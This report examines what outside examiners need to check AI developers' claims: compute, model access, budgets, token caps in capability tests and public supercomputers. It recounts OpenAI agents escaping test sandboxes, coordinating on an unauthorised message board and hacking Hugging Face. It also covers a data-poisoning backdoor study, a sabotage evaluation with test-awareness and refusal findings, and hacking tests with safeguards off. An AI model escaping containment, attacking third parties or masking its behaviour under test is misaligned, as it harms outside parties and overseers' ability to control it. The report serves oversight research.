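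The lie-detection result comes from real language models, which makes it more credible that the first hidden layer is useful, at least for short replies and familiar lies. The probe's size mattered little, and a much simpler statistical method did about as well as the best probes. These results don't show how well an examiner would do with a larger closed model, or with an agent that works for hours and hides one false statement among thousands of true ones.

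The records of the work show that this check took little compute, though the experiments can't show that compute in the ordinary sense is unimportant. Running the four language models over nearly 21,000 transcripts took 2.4 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). An examiner with 500 chips for two weeks would have 168,000 chip-hours. The models only had to read existing replies, whereas a capability test makes the model do the work repeatedly.

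An examiner who wants to detect lies in a model's short replies can get enough chips from almost any supplier. If the model is closed, however, the examiner still depends on the developer or its cloud partners for access to the hidden layers.

The most valuable resource differed between the tasks. The safest conclusion is that a rule granting every examiner the same level of model access will give some of them access they don't need and leave others unable to do their job.

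### Claims that a company followed its own procedure

Suppose a company promises not to release a model until its safety team has approved it. To check whether the company kept this promise, an examiner needs the version of the policy in force at the time, the dated approval, the test results the team had seen, and a chance to ask team members whether anyone pressured them to approve the release. Querying the model will not show whether the team approved it.

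AI developers often keep poor records of their decisions. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report that many developers regard documentation as slow and optional, partly because staff move quickly between projects. Companies can audit themselves, but they rarely share the results, and outsiders tend not to trust these audits. An outside examiner can compare documents with system logs and interview the people involved. If nobody wrote down a decision at the time, the examiner has to rely on the memories of people with a stake in the findings.

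*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that examiners should look at a whole company as well as its models. It calls for access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff, and records of how the company divides its compute. If a company has promised to devote a certain share of its chips to safety research, an examiner could use the compute records to check that promise. The examiner could also compare those records with the bills from the company's cloud provider.

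Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the result. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted the scheme, but admitting that nobody can yet deliver the higher levels does little to win that work.

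A company can change its model or safeguards soon after an audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. An examiner therefore needs continuing access, which the developer can withdraw at any point unless a contract or law prevents it.

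### What OpenAI granted its outside investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

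Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices but invited them back twice, for a total of six. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from the last week of that period.

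The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at their request.

The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had quarantined the model's weights. There was a good safety reason for the quarantine, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had already done and could not test whether it would behave the same way under different conditions.

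OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say the report notes every other redaction that was important to their conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

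With these resources, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The check was sensible, but the messages and transcripts both came from OpenAI, so it could not reveal anything missing from both.

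The agreement's terms were much less suited to checking OpenAI's conduct. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. An outsider would want to know what OpenAI's procedures required at that point and whether staff followed them, but the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

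OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. METR has suggested that a full inquiry, including into what caused an agent's behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

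The investigators call the arrangement an excellent precedent and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

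Compute also affected how the investigators read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied and which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. An examiner with its own chips could have checked the analysis by having an unrelated open-weight model read the same transcripts, but only if OpenAI had let the transcripts leave its systems.

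## How much computing and money a capability test needs

Checking a claim that a model can't do something dangerous usually takes more compute than any other kind of check, because the model has to attempt the task itself many times. Every token costs money, so the total cost helps determine whether an examiner can pay for the test alone or has to accept help from the companies it examines.

Most of these tests now use agents, models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. At each step the model rereads the record of its earlier steps, so a long task can use millions of tokens. Examiners therefore set a cap, and an agent that reaches it without finishing fails that run. Researchers call the compute a model uses on a task "test-time compute" and usually count it in tokens.

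### Why a capped test gives only a lower bound

Suppose an agent makes five attempts to break into a test computer. With no token limit, it would succeed after 3 million tokens on one attempt, 8 million on another and 40 million on a third, and would fail on the other two however long it worked. The same agent would score zero out of five with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, two with a cap of 10 million, and three with a cap of 50 million.

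McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, write this as a curve. For each run i, s is the final score (1 for success, 0 for failure) and κ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The average score at a cap of t tokens, over N runs, is:

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all runs where κᵢ ≤ t

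Raising the cap t can add successes but can't remove any, so the score at one cap is a lower bound on the score at every higher cap. If the score stops rising before the cap, it is probably close to the best that this method of testing can get out of the model. If the score is still rising at the cap, the examiner doesn't know how much higher it would go.

The formula counts a correct answer at any point in a run, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the agent's first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. A high score at a large cap is therefore most worrying where the user can recognise success. For example, a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's advice on growing a virus might not find out for weeks.

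Caps can also be useful for comparing models. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that AISI kept a low cap in one analysis because, without it, success rates were too high to distinguish the models. METR considers a score at one fixed budget good enough when a larger budget makes little difference, but unsatisfactory when scores keep rising.

### What AISI found when it raised the cap

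In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They added data that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models took all seven. Each model did five runs of each task. In the main experiment, each model did five more runs per task under a second condition, so the researchers could compare agents that learned whether each answer was right with agents that didn't.

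The agents could submit up to 999 new answers in a run. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the older parts. The table compares the highest cap that other testers typically use with the cap in this study. It also gives the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where the gain is in points on its own scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical cap (tokens) | AISI's cap | Average gain |
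|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

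TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro normally limit time or steps instead of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalent caps. The gains on these two benchmarks were small partly because they started high. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, and the models differed widely.

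HealthBench is the clear exception, as agents given more than 600 times the usual number of tokens gained almost nothing. All six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes. An agent answering a medical question has no such check. It may also lack the necessary knowledge, which more thinking wouldn't supply.

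But the plateau depends partly on how the agent uses its tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. An examiner who took the flat curve as the models' limit would have underestimated them, at least for a user who can tell which of ten answers is best.

The cybersecurity results are very different from those on HealthBench. AISI's suite has 71 tasks in which an agent must break into a small system and find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, only after using more than 10 million tokens.

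AISI had seen the same pattern in earlier work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token cap raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Each gain therefore costs twice as much as the one before. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

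The cap also changes AISI's estimate of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. If a government had decided to restrict any model that could do a full working day of hacking, the rule would have covered these models when tested at the higher cap but not at the lower one.

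Low token caps can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI had estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. In its newer study, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

An outsider often can't tell whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources, mostly company announcements, leaderboards and papers, that described tests on the five public benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit.

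### Longer tasks need more tokens

To see what sets the cost of a run, AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each one it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The two are related by a power law:

Tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. As a rough guide, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions.

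A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety. One of AISI's larger tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

The figure for week-long work is the least certain. If an hour-long task needs 5 million tokens, the power law gives between 66 million and 200 million for a 40-hour week, well short of billions. But AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. An examiner also needs to set the token cap well above the fewest tokens a success can take, or it will miss runs that would succeed with more. Results vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and cyber tasks.

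### Why "cannot" costs more to verify than "can"

An examiner who wants to show that a model can do a task can stop at the first success, which takes 1/p runs on average if each run succeeds with probability p. Ruling out a success rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about three times as many runs (3/p) when p is small, and all of them must fail. Each failing run also tends to cost more, because a successful run can end as soon as the agent succeeds, while a failing one continues until it reaches the cap or the agent gets stuck repeating itself.

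AISI's published costs suggest that ruling out a capability can cost much more than observing it. With a cap of 50 million tokens, its cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an examiner would need ten runs on average to see a success, costing up to $600. Ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 failures and up to $1,740. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 failures and up to about $17,900. Doing that for all 71 tasks in AISI's suite could cost almost $1.3 million.

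Five runs per task, the number AISI used, give much weaker evidence than this. Five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45% (0.55^5 is about 0.05). The full suite combines 355 runs, so it gives a better estimate of the model's average performance, but AISI warned that its earlier samples were too small to give precise success rates.

Even 299 failures are evidence only about the method the examiner used, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple setup. An examiner can report that the model failed with a particular method, cap and number of runs. A developer's claim that its model "cannot" do something deserves no more confidence than those details support.

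### The price of a test

This example gives the cost of two tests. The first is AISI's 71-task cyber suite, priced at both a low and a high token cap. The second is a hypothetical suite of 20 week-long tasks, with an assumed cap of 2 billion tokens. Both tests use five runs per task.

The example also assumes a price of $1.20 per million tokens. AISI's most expensive run at a 50-million-token cap cost less than $60, so a run that used the whole cap cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. Developers usually charge far more for text a leading model writes, but most of an agent's tokens come from rereading its own record, and developers discount those tokens heavily.

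| Test | Total tokens | Cost at $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 71 cyber tasks, 2.5 million tokens per run | 0.89 billion | $1,100 |
| 71 cyber tasks, 50 million tokens per run | 17.75 billion | $21,300 |
| 20 week-long tasks, 2 billion tokens per run | 200 billion | $240,000 |

These totals assume that every run uses its whole cap. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the cyber suite with the high cap would cost only about $3,600. The estimate for the week-long suite could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That suite would cost $24,000 if 200 million tokens per run were enough, as the power law suggests, or $2.4 million if the newest models cost ten times as much per token.

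A hard test can be cheap when the model succeeds. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to a Russian security news report, Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026).

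For an open-weight model, the examiner could process the tokens on rented chips or its own. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that an eight-chip server in its own service generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. At that speed, 500 chips would process 200 billion tokens in about 60 hours, even if the agents generated every token. Less well-tuned software would be slower, but 500 chips for two weeks should be more than enough for a model of that kind.

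Adding chips does little to speed up a single run, because an agent has to finish each step before it starts the next. Suppose 2% of a 2-billion-token run is new text and the model writes 100 tokens a second. Writing that text alone would take more than four and a half days. An examiner can do all 100 runs at the same time, but if it gets the model a week before release, it has time for only one round and can't fix a mistake in the test and repeat the runs.

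The developer of a closed model also limits how fast an examiner can work, and even an examiner that pays full price has to ask for a higher limit. OpenAI first allowed the Hugging Face investigators 40 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the week-long suite would take at least three and a half days. At 2 million tokens a minute, it would take 69 days.

### What examiners have to spend

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. In November ABC News reported that the centre's allocation was $10 million a year. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, including $16 million for faster testing of advanced models, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress.

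The bill to write the centre into law would raise its funding to $20 million, as Transformer reported in July. Some lawmakers wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in an earlier draft, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling.

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News says CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget. The two comparisons use different figures for CAISSI, but both imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

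HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. If spread over three years, it would add about $54 million a year. The same package includes a separate AI biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

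The most detailed public estimate of what the American centre needs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. It listed the jobs that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan gives the centre and estimated how many people each would take. A limited version that could run basic evaluations and write basic standards would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" version that could do every job the plan gives it would cost $84 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on the centre as Britain spends on its counterpart, the figure would be $850 million.

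IFP's model starts with people. It assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and adds a further 10% to staff costs for other expenses. It then adds 10% of this base for outside contracts and 8% for compute. The total is therefore 1.18 times the base, which gives:

Base = $84 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ $71.2 million

Compute = 8% of $71.2 million ≈ $5.7 million

The same arithmetic implies a staff of roughly 180 for the $84 million version and 57 for the $26 million one.

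The next table shows how many full tests these sums would buy. A full test here means the cyber suite with the high cap plus the week-long suite, which together cost about $261,000. The top row assumes that CAISSI spends 8% of its base on compute, based on IFP's proportions, but its real spending may differ.

| Yearly budget | Compute | Cyber suites with the high cap | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
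| $15 million (CAISSI in 2026) | $1.0 million | 47 | 3 |
| $26 million (limited) | $1.8 million | 82 | 6 |
| $84 million (equipped) | $5.7 million | 267 | 21 |

Even the smallest of these budgets could pay for the cyber suite on every important new model, but week-long tests are harder to afford. The $600,000 of donated tokens that a thief took from METR would have paid for about two week-long tests. An examiner testing for hacking, biology and automated AI research might need three per model, or 21 a year for seven models. It would need more to test a model with and without its safeguards, or to repeat a test after the developer changed something.

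These counts depend on the cost of the week-long suite, which is uncertain. If each run needs only 200 million tokens, the $84 million centre could afford about 125 full tests and CAISSI about 22. If tokens cost ten times as much, the larger centre could afford two and CAISSI none. IFP set compute at a flat 8% rather than estimating it from the length of the tests, so $5.7 million is a starting point for an examiner planning many week-long tests.

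### Forecasting from cheaper runs

An examiner might avoid most of this cost by running short tests and predicting the results of longer ones. This is plausible because AISI found that each doubling of the token cap adds about the same number of points. In its example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. An examiner who stopped at 10 million would have seen about 17%, and could have extended the line to predict 30% at 50 million. That would save up to four-fifths of the tokens.

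The same line predicts a success rate of about 59% at 2 billion tokens, but this prediction is much less reliable. The line has to bend at some point because a success rate can't go above 100%. The cheap runs don't show where that will happen, and on HealthBench it happened almost immediately.

Forecasting is hardest for the tasks where it is most needed. On The Last Ones, runs capped at 10 million tokens would have produced no complete successes to base a forecast on. Forecasters can use AISI's record of how many of the test's 32 steps an agent finishes, but an agent that gets halfway through an attack may not be able to finish it.

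AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which raising the cap no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Even a rough forecast could help an examiner decide which models and tasks deserve the expensive runs. But if a developer claims that its model can't carry out a week-long attack, a forecast from ten-hour tasks is weak support, because nobody has measured the model's performance on tasks that long.

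### Falling prices

As tokens get cheaper, a fixed test that is too expensive today may be affordable next year. Research quoted in METR's review found that a given level of capability became "dramatically cheaper over time", while the best available performance kept requiring higher spending.

Examiners mostly have to pay for the best available performance, since each new model can attempt longer tasks than the last. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow almost sixfold in a year. Under AISI's power law, tasks at the limit of a model's ability would then need 3.4 to 5.9 times as many tokens. The price per token would have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of testing level. Prices for older models have sometimes fallen that fast, but examiners have to pay the new model's price. AISI warns that the relationship between task length and token use may change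 as models learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

Lower prices help attackers as well. If $1,000 buys a criminal ten times as many tokens as it did a year ago, a test with last year's token cap no longer represents what that criminal could do. A cap set in money makes more sense than one set in tokens. An examiner could, for instance, set the cap at $10,000 to cover attackers with up to that much to spend on one target, and let the number of tokens rise as prices fall. Each run would then cost roughly the same, so the examiner could plan for it.

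### Staff and legal authority

For many tests, staff cost far more than tokens. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Antipov. One engineer for that long would cost about $146,000 at IFP's rate, almost 3,000 times the price of the fastest run, and such a project probably needs several engineers. IFP also points out that staff have to try different agent setups and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because of a faulty question.

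AISI's experience with cyber tests suggests that capability tests can become too easy within months. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI then built harder networks, and by December two models could reliably beat the hardest. IFP expects tests to last for many years once the centre has built them, which would let it move engineers to other work. If tests last only months, an examiner will need engineers to build new ones permanently, and staff will still take most of the budget even if compute grows well beyond 8% of it.

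A larger staff budget doesn't guarantee that an examiner can hire the people it needs. IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200, at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and the centre would need special authority to pay senior researchers more. Leading AI companies compete for the same people and can offer much more. Staff who expect to work for a developer later may also be reluctant to annoy it.

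Transformer argues that CAISI is limited more by its lack of legal authority than by its funding, and that even a budget the size of AISI's might not let it do its job. This is clearly true when the developer of an unreleased model refuses to cooperate.

But AISI has no such right either, and its money and staff seem to have made a difference. Developers had let both AISI and the less well-funded American centre test their models. According to Transformer, the developers' documents that credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the American centre.

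## Publicly owned computers for examiners

A government can also give an examiner computing power directly, instead of money to buy it. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely defines "public compute" as any government-funded initiative that gives particular groups access to computing. The definition covers both a state-owned supercomputer and a voucher for Amazon's cloud, but the two have very different effects on an examiner's independence.

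### State machines, reserved shares and vouchers

An examiner can run tests on a state-owned computer without a cloud company's consent. But most public computers have many users, and a ministry or research council decides who goes first. An examiner that has to wait four months for its turn can't finish a report due next month, so it depends on the cloud companies as much as before.

Under a reserved share, the government sets aside part of a publicly owned computer for the examiner, which decides for itself what to run and when. This reduces dependence on private providers more than the other arrangements do, because the examiner can use the computer at short notice. The examiner still needs the goodwill of the ministry that granted the share.

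A government voucher for time on private machines lowers an examiner's costs but doesn't add a supplier, and Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes may only subsidise the dominant companies. But a voucher is safer than credits donated by a cloud company, because the company can't cancel it after an unwelcome finding. If several clouds accept the voucher, the examiner can also switch between them more cheaply.

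The UK Government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credits for private clouds. Firms had one week in July to apply, and the government planned to hold a ballot if demand was too high. A scheme like this could help a small company that tests models, but not if the company needs chips the same week a developer offers it a new model.

### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

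Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's most powerful supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100 with a general-purpose processor. The government paid for it. The University of Bristol bought it from the American company HPE and runs it. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, put the cost of the hardware and its data centre at more than £200 million. Electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million over an expected life of five to six years.

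The full system opened to users about two years after the university first discussed the machine with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in August 2023. Supercomputers of this size normally take three to five years, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. An examiner that has just lost its cloud provider can't wait even two years, so a public machine helps only if it is already running.

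Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public machines that British researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. When AIRR opened in July 2025, its other machine was Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. DSIT plans to expand AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The figure of 21 is generous because it is the speed the chips could reach by skipping half of the multiplications in a calculation, which most models don't allow.

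Under DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), AISI has its own track within AIRR and allocates that capacity itself, so that it can "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". The roadmap doesn't state the size of the track. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that is the combined value of AIRR and the national supercomputer programme, and it doesn't show how many chips AISI can use on a given day.

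Other British examiners have no such track. UKRI, the government's research funding agency, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI through its *AIRR compute opportunity*. It prioritises fields such as fusion, medicine and materials, but not testing AI companies' claims. Applicants review one another's proposals, and the agency partly randomises the awards. This is a reasonable way to share a scarce resource among scientists, but an examiner trying to test a product before its launch could hardly plan on winning an award.

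The same offer lets the agency and DSIT pause other users' work for "urgent national requirements". The government could therefore free up computing capacity for AISI to run tests before an important release, if ministers thought the tests urgent.

### What AISI has run there

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the first pilots. Jason Gwartz of AISI, in a talk summarised in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, described the machine as critical to AISI's safety research. Staff use it for everything from daily coding to training and fine-tuning models. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training.)

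The best-documented project is a study of data poisoning by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Developers train models on text from the open web, where an attacker could plant documents that make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a particular phrase. The team trained models of different sizes and found that about 250 such documents were enough for all of them, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The team used Isambard-AI, according to the acknowledgements in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

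AISI has also shared its computing time with outsiders. Geodesic Research, a British AI safety group, trained language models from scratch to test whether stories about badly behaved AI make a model behave worse. They did, and stories about well-behaved AI made models behave better, even when they made up only 0.1% of the training text. An outside customer of a closed model couldn't run this experiment, because it requires control over all of the model's training text.

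Even with free use of a public computer, Geodesic still relied on private companies. In a later paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the group thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic for API credits. It used those two companies' models to write training text and grade results. An open-weight model running on Isambard-AI could have done both jobs, though perhaps less well.

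These projects study how models behave in general. They make AISI better at examining companies, but they don't check companies' claims about the models they sell. AISI's main published alignment test of 2026 did examine commercial models, but its report doesn't mention Isambard-AI or any other supercomputer. All four models were closed, so Isambard-AI could not have run them without the developers' weights.

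### How far 5,448 chips go

If every chip in Isambard-AI worked all year, the machine would supply:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million chip-hours

Each chip counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. OpenAI was using an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 320 times as many. Even AIRR's planned capacity for 2030, about 109,000, is a sixteenth of that.

This ratio would matter a great deal if examiners had to train competing models, but testing takes far less computing, as a comparison with A.X K1 shows. The developers of this South Korean open-weight model, which has 519 billion parameters, trained it on 1,024 to 1,536 chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

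| Job | Chip-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of week-long tasks (200 billion tokens) | 30,000 | 0.06% |
| 500 chips for two weeks | 168,000 | 0.35% |
| Training A.X K1 | 1.8–2.7 million | 4–6% |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 130 million | 272% |

The first row assumes the speed DeepSeek reported for its own well-tuned service. The last row uses Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days.

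Training a model takes more computing than testing it, partly because training uses more text. A.X K1 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as in the week-long tests. Each token also takes about three times as much computing in training as in a finished model, because training involves calculating how to adjust every weight as well as producing an answer. Beyond training, developers use their chips to serve customers and to try out ideas that fail, and an examiner has little need to do either on that scale.

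An examiner needs to train models to answer some questions. To check a claim that a certain kind of data made a model safer, for example, it might have to train two models, one with the data and one without. Isambard-AI could train fairly large models, but not a copy of the newest model from OpenAI or Google.

### Open-weight models

A public computer helps most when the developer has published the model's weights. The examiner can then download them, run them without telling the developer, inspect every hidden layer, and use further training to remove the model's safeguards. The developer can't slow the test down, see the questions or withdraw the model halfway through.

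The model has to fit in the machine's memory. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The memory a model of that size needs depends on how precisely the examiner stores each parameter:

Memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A trillion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB). The table adds 20% for the working memory the model needs to process text, though many long agent runs at once would need more.

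Isambard-AI's chips sit in groups of four, called nodes. Each node has about 864 GB of memory, of which 384 GB is fast memory attached directly to the AI processors. A model runs best if it fits entirely in the fast memory.

| Bits per parameter | Weights | With working memory | Nodes, using all memory | Nodes, using fast memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 2 | 4 |
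| 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | 1 | 2 |

Even the most demanding version needs only seven nodes (28 chips), about 0.5% of the machine. Storing the parameters less precisely saves memory but can change the model's answers slightly, so an examiner should use the same precision as the product it is checking.

A test on Isambard-AI supports a finding about the published weights, which anyone can download and misuse. That finding may not apply to the developer's own service, which may add filters, hidden instructions or a newer version of the weights. To check a claim about the service, the examiner still has to send questions to the developer's service.

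### Closed models on the developer's servers

Publicly owned chips do little for an examiner that can reach a model only through an API. The examiner still needs the developer to provide access to the model, as AISI's alignment test shows. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research. They had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the Anthropic models often refused to help.

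The researchers could read the Anthropic models' full chains of thought, but not GPT-5's. They counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. One Anthropic model mentioned this in up to 36% of cases and GPT-5 in none. But GPT-5 may have mentioned it in reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden, so outsiders can conclude very little from the zero.

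One of the Anthropic models was an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. For one comparison, the researchers had to use the released version instead because of "availability issues". This probably did little harm, since they expected the two versions to behave alike and had some evidence for it. But they wouldn't have needed to switch versions if they'd had a copy of the weights.

AISI also used an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the users and run the scenarios. It could remove this part of its reliance by running an open-weight model on the publicly owned Isambard-AI instead. Souly and colleagues chose Sonnet because it did best in their early trials, so AISI would have to accept a weaker model or find an open-weight one that is as good.

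### Closed weights on a public machine

A developer could also lend the examiner a copy of its weights to run on a public computer. The examiner would then have most of the freedom it has with an open-weight model. It would still need the developer's agreement for each model, but the developer could no longer see the examiner's questions or limit the number of tokens.

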